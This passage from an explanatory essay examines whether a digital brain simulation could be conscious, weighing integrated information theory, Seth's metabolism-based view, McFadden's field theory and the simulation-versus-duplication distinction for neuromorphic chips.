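Marshall and colleagues cite several facts about the brain in support of the theory. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but seems unnecessary for consciousness, and its circuits are modular and mostly run in one direction. People can lose consciousness in a seizure, when neurons fire together so much that the brain has few distinct states, and in deep sleep, when slow waves interrupt the interactions between regions. The theory also inspired a clinical test in which doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of its electrical response. The test distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients well.

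This evidence suggests that consciousness in humans needs activity that is both varied and connected. It does not show that the hardware matters apart from what it does. A functionalist can accept all of these findings, because an accurate brain simulation would have the same activity in its stored voltages, and a simulated magnetic pulse would produce an equally complex response.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a more general problem, the unfolding argument. For any network with loops, an engineer can design one without loops that gives the same outputs over a limited time, like the unfolded circuit in the previous section. Integrated information theory implies that the original may be conscious and that the unfolded network, taken as a whole, is not. But researchers test theories of consciousness mainly against what people report, and both networks would give the same reports.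 The theory is wrong if the unfolded network's reports are trustworthy, and if they aren't, no report could confirm what the theory implies about that network.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) turns this into a circuit someone could build on a table. The circuit uses eight internal states to control a tollbooth barrier. One version has feedback and a Φ above zero. Another behaves identically, but its signals flow only forwards and its Φ is zero. As with the loop and the counter, the difference comes from how the designer encodes the states in bits.

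Marshall and colleagues reply that researchers should first test the theory on healthy adults, who are certainly conscious, and then extend it to harder cases. They add that function and experience may go together in humans because of evolution. This approach is reasonable for judging infants or brain-injured patients, but much weaker for computers, because no experiment on healthy adults changes the brain's physical structure while keeping everything it does the same. Unfolding a human brain isn't practical either, since one second of activity at NEURON's default time step would take 40,000 copies of every component. The same difficulty affects every theory that distinguishes between machines with identical behaviour, including the version of functionalism that Kanai and Ma defend.

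If the theory is right, a perfect simulation of every molecule in a brain would be no more conscious than a spreadsheet running on the same computer. But according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural brain.

### Metabolism and self-maintenance

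Seth defends the view that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His argument begins with predictive processing, a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Some of these predictions are about the inside of the body, such as blood pressure. They serve mainly to keep the body alive, and Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because of this role.

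The next step applies the same idea to single cells. A cell has to stay within a narrow range of conditions, so the states it is likely to be found in are few. Physicists measure how unexpected an observation o is by −ln p(o), where p(o) is its probability. An observation with a probability of 99 per cent scores 0.01, and one with a probability of 1 per cent scores 4.6. Living things keep the long-run average low. They cannot calculate it directly, but they can reduce a related quantity, the variational free energy:

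F = D − ln p(o).

D measures how far the system's estimate of the causes of its observations is from the best possible estimate. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than −ln p(o), and a system that keeps F low therefore also avoids unexpected states. Under some simplifying assumptions, F can be treated as a prediction error. Seth argues that perception and metabolism are therefore continuous, and perhaps in some physical sense the same process.

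Cells also produce themselves by rebuilding their own parts and maintaining the membrane that separates them from their surroundings, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Seth thinks this means what a neuron does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of. For example, some spikes appear to protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so the same spike may both send a signal and help maintain the cell.

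A simulation can calculate self-production without carrying it out. When the bacterium described earlier grew and divided in a computer simulation, the two GPUs running it did not rebuild any of their own parts or produce new GPUs. If experience depends on real self-production, adding mitochondria and protein synthesis to a simulated brain would not meet that requirement.

Seth's argument is weakest in the step from what explains consciousness to what constitutes it, a distinction he draws himself. The claim that we can understand human experience only by considering that we are living organisms is easier to defend, but it is compatible with a conscious simulation of a brain and its body. The objection depends on the stronger claim that consciousness requires the living material itself. Variational free energy does little to support this claim, because it is defined by probabilities and a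 program can reduce it too. Seth replies that in an organism the process is continuous and tied to its material, but he acknowledges that researchers still dispute the link between variational and thermodynamic free energy.

Self-production is also slow compared with experience. If a neuron replaces a fifth of its PSD-95 every day, it replaces about one molecule in four million during a tenth of a second, which is long enough to see a flash of light. Pumps and mitochondria do operate on this timescale, but a computer also needs a continuous supply of energy. A defender who says that experience depends on the energy supply rather than on rebuilding would have to explain why ATP counts and electricity does not.

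Self-production is not sufficient for consciousness either, since bacteria produce themselves and Seth does not claim that they are conscious. Conscious organisms may differ in that they combine many signals from the body and the surroundings to survive. Combining signals seems to be something a system does, and a simulation could copy it.

Seth also cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that replacing living neurons with non-living parts would inevitably change how the brain works inside and how the person behaves, because metabolism, electric fields and precise timing all affect neural activity. There would then be no reason to expect experience to survive. This challenges the assumption behind Joe's case, but it is partly about feasibility. A simulation that included these influences accurately enough would behave like the original, and the argument gives no separate reason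 to deny that it had experiences.

Bekkers and Ciaunica avoid this difficulty by using "consciousness" more broadly, to mean the process of living through events. In their view, this process continues in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, and no computer undergoes it. A patient whose toe is amputated under anaesthesia has, in this sense, experienced the loss without feeling anything. But the description objection is about feeling. Bekkers and Ciaunica reply that any feeling in a machine without a life would be so unlike ours that it would need another name. Even if so, a researcher planning to simulate pain would still want to know whether the machine felt it.

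### Electromagnetic fields

The biologist Johnjoe McFadden proposes that consciousness is located in the brain's electromagnetic field. Neurons are separate cells, but their electric fields overlap and add up at every point in space. McFadden thinks this explains how information from scattered neurons forms a single experience. He also thinks the field in turn affects which neurons fire.

The field's strength depends heavily on whether neurons fire in sync. If 10,000 neurons each contribute one unit and all rise and fall together, the total is 10,000 units. If their timing is random, most contributions cancel and the total is typically about 100. McFadden's theory therefore fits the observation that conscious perception often accompanies synchronised firing. It fits seizures less well, because people often lose consciousness during them even though firing is highly synchronised. So a strong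 field cannot be enough for consciousness.

Another objection is that patients stay conscious inside MRI scanners, whose magnetic fields are more than a trillion times stronger than the brain's own. The objection is not decisive, because a steady magnetic field exerts no force on charges at rest and may leave the pattern of electric fields in the brain almost unchanged.

Simulating the brain's electromagnetic field is much easier than producing it. The program could store the field's strength on a coarse grid and use those values to adjust the timing of spikes. The chips would have electromagnetic fields too, but these would depend on the computer's clock and circuit layout and would look nothing like a brain's.

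McFadden's theory has an advantage here because it gives the field a causal role, which the earlier experiments on spike timing in rat cortex support. But an accurate simulation would calculate the field's effects on spikes, and the simulated person would behave accordingly. The theory also needs the claim that the field matters in itself, beyond its effects on neurons, and those experiments do not bear on that claim.

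### Continuous dynamics

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their view biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute, but argue that they do so differently from ordinary computers. In a brain, discrete events such as spikes take place within continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations, the different scales cannot be separated, and the limited energy supply shapes the whole process. On this view, a digital program is the wrong kind of computation for a mind.

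Limited precision is not a good reason to believe this. A compartment 1 micrometre long and 1 micrometre thick has a capacitance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ farads, so each ion that crosses its membrane changes the voltage by

(1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹) ÷ (3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ volts,

or 0.005 millivolts. Random thermal motion makes the voltage vary by about 0.4 millivolts. Near −60 millivolts, ordinary 32-bit numbers are 0.000004 millivolts apart, so they are over a thousand times finer than the effect of one ion and about 100,000 times finer than the thermal noise. If some process did need more precision, the programmer could use 64-bit numbers.

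A more interesting difference is timing. Seth points out that in the standard theory of computation only the order of steps matters, so an operator could pause a brain simulation for an hour between two steps without changing the results. A brain cannot pause like this, because its currents keep flowing. If experience depends on activity unfolding in real time, a paused or unevenly running simulation might not have it. But simulated people would not notice the pause, and nobody has explained why physical continuity should matter to them when its absence changes nothing they think or remember.

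Some theorists argue instead from chip design. Engineers test processors to make sure they follow the programmed steps, and they correct or suppress any deviation. The theorists conclude that if consciousness has to make a physical difference to what happens next, it can't do so in a chip. The argument works if consciousness is something added to the computation. But computational functionalists think consciousness is the computation, which determines every step the chip takes, so it can make a difference without any deviation from the program.

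### Why finer detail would not help

If any of these properties matters in itself, adding detail to a simulation does not supply it. The added detail consists of more numbers and more accurate ones, and the computer is still the same kind of hardware. A device much simpler than the simulation might be conscious if it physically had the property.

| Property that matters | What a digital simulation does with it | A device that might have it |
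|---|---|---|
| Physical constitution (Lerchner) | Represents it with symbols | Lerchner does not specify one |
| Integrated causal structure | Spreads it over stored numbers and shared circuits | A chip wired like a brain |
| Metabolism and self-production | Calculates the reactions | Artificial living cells |
| Electromagnetic field | Stores its strength on a grid | A device that produces a similar field |
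| Continuous dynamics | Approximates them in short steps | An analogue circuit |

The proposals therefore disagree about machines other than ordinary computers. A chip wired like a brain might satisfy integrated information theory, but it would not be alive. Seth thinks conscious machines become more plausible as they become more brain-like or more lifelike, but he would still want a reason to think the chip's material was suitable. Artificial living cells would be more plausible candidates on Seth's view, but they would form one large complex, as integrated information theory defines it, only if they interacted in the right way.

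### Simulating and duplicating with neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, are the most practical way to test these ideas. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* sets out when such a chip would duplicate a brain instead of only simulating it. A machine simulates a brain if its physical states correspond to the states of a scientific model of that brain. To duplicate the brain, the machine must also have the kinds of physical property that the model describes, and the same kinds of cause must change them.

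The paper illustrates this with a model of a forest fire, in which each square of a grid is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree. A laptop can simulate the fire by storing two bits for each square. Students can also simulate it with candles on a chessboard, lighting and removing them according to the model's rules. The candles really burn, but the students decide which one burns next. If the students instead use matches placed close enough to light each other, heat spreads the fire as it does in a forest. The matches then duplicate the fire in the respects that the model covers.

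The paper then applies the test to a published brain model with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. The model has two equations for each neuron and four for each synapse, about two billion in all. A duplicate would need a vast number of parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses. The neurons would have to spike, and their signals would have to depend on moving ions. The synapses would have to respond to dopamine and enzymes and show both short-term and long-term plasticity. The parts would also need the right connections. Existing devices separately meet nearly all of these conditions, but no single device comes close to meeting them all.

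A less demanding aim is to duplicate the brain's computations in a different material. The parts can then have any physical properties, as long as some measurable quantity rises and falls in proportion to each variable in the model. A digital computer does not meet this condition. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, the number 1 has seven bits set to 1, while the number 2 has only one. If a charged capacitor stores each 1, doubling a simulated voltage from 1 to 2 millivolts reduces the number of charged capacitors from seven to one. In an analogue chip, a real voltage can double when the simulated voltage does. The strength of a synapse can be represented by the conductance of a memristor, a component whose resistance changes with the current that has passed through it.

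By this standard, many neuromorphic chips only simulate neurons. The paper's survey includes digital chips optimised for parallel processing, such as Intel's first Loihi, the predecessor of the chips in Hala Point. Such digital chips still store a neuron's state as a binary number. An analogue chip with a separate component for each neuron and synapse is a better candidate, though so far only for small networks.

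### Objections to the distinction

One of the five objections the paper answers is that whether something is a duplicate should not depend on a model. The paper replies that a duplicate never shares every property of the original, so somebody has to say which ones count. A mechanical heart duplicates the way a heart pumps blood. A heart printed from living cells duplicates its tissue but cannot pump well enough to replace it. Each is a duplicate with respect to a different model. This is a good answer for hearts, but nobody can use the account to decide whether a chip is conscious without first knowing which model of the brain captures consciousness.

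The paper argues that physical systems can count as duplicates even if no two match exactly, because scientists already accept models within a margin of error and can use the same margin for duplicates. One objection is that anything could count as a duplicate of anything else if the model ignores enough detail. For example, if a model treats a forest fire in Germany as a duplicate of one in Portugal and leaves out everything else about both countries, Germany would seem to be a duplicate of Portugal. The paper answers that the model describes only the fires, so it supports no conclusions about the countries.

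The remaining two objections matter more for simulated brains. The first is that the numbers stored in a computer may be real properties of its capacitors, just as temperature is a real property although no single molecule has one. The paper's reply is that hotter and colder are objective, while the number that a set of bits represents depends on a convention. The bits that stand for 1 in the 32-bit floating-point format stand for 1,065,353,216 if the programmer treats them as a whole number.

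That reply leaves out the rest of the computer. Once a processor is running a particular program, its circuits treat the bits in one way and not the other. If a simulated neuron fires when its stored voltage passes a threshold, the processor's comparison circuit physically separates the patterns above the threshold from those below it. The behaviour of the whole machine would therefore reveal the order of the stored numbers, even though a voltmeter on one capacitor would not. The paper's second reply does not depend on conventions. The capacitors for two connected neurons are no more directly linked than those for two unconnected ones, so the computer's wiring does not match the network's. This is much the same point as in integrated information theory, and it matters for consciousness only if direct physical links do.

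The last objection is that a simulation's virtual neurons and their virtual voltages really exist, and so duplicate the originals. The paper answers that virtual voltages are not voltages. It also cites Beisbart's argument that a calculation does not determine what its virtual objects are, since the same program could describe trees catching fire from their neighbours or patients catching a disease. This argument is a strong reason not to say that a computer contains burning trees, but it has less force against computational functionalism, which identifies a mind with the pattern of influences and does not need the stored numbers to be voltages.

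### Evidence when the reports stay the same

Researchers could answer some of these questions by calculation. Marshall and colleagues plan to work out the cause–effect structure of a neuromorphic computer, first on its own and then while it simulates another system. The computer might have hardly any structure as a whole, a rich structure unrelated to the system it simulates, or one that resembles that system's. The work will be difficult because there are about 8 × 10³⁴ ways to divide even 117 units into two groups, and the shortcuts that made the earlier computer manageable to analyze relied on its bottlenecks, which neuromorphic chips lack. The result would show what the theory implies about such chips, but not whether the theory is true.

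People's reports are the main source of evidence about whether experience depends on one of these properties, and they can show that a property is involved in human consciousness. Nick Lane, whose work Seth describes, proposes that anaesthetics act by disrupting processes in mitochondria that produce electromagnetic fields. If drugs that affected mitochondria in this way always removed experience, and similar drugs that spared them never did, mitochondria would clearly be important. But the drugs would also change how neurons fire, since patients under anaesthetic stop responding. A functionalist would say that consciousness disappeared because the firing changed, and that a simulation with the same changes would lose consciousness too.

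An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to change the property without changing the firing. Integrated information theory implies that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired, but not if something prevents it from firing. Researchers could therefore test the theory by briefly blocking neurons that happen to be silent, which should change the person's experience if the theory is right. But if those neurons would have stayed silent anyway, every other neuron would fire as before and the person would give the same report, which would fit both the theory and its rivals.

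The same applies to fields and metabolism. If a change in either one alters neurons' firing, an accurate simulation will reproduce the effect. If the change does not alter firing, nobody can report it. In both cases, a simulated person would insist that they are conscious, because the simulation copies the processes that lead a real person to say so.

Evidence can still count against some of the proposals. McFadden holds that the conscious field influences what people do. If researchers could cancel the brain's natural field with an applied one and found no change in firing or behaviour, that would count heavily against his theory. Seth's view would lose support if knowing the details of metabolism did not improve predictions about experience based on the pattern of firing. It would gain some support if those details explained features such as mood better than any account based on signalling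 alone, because a theory that explains more about the one kind of consciousness we can study is a better guide to other kinds. Even then, a functionalist could build the same details into a simulation and claim the same explanation.
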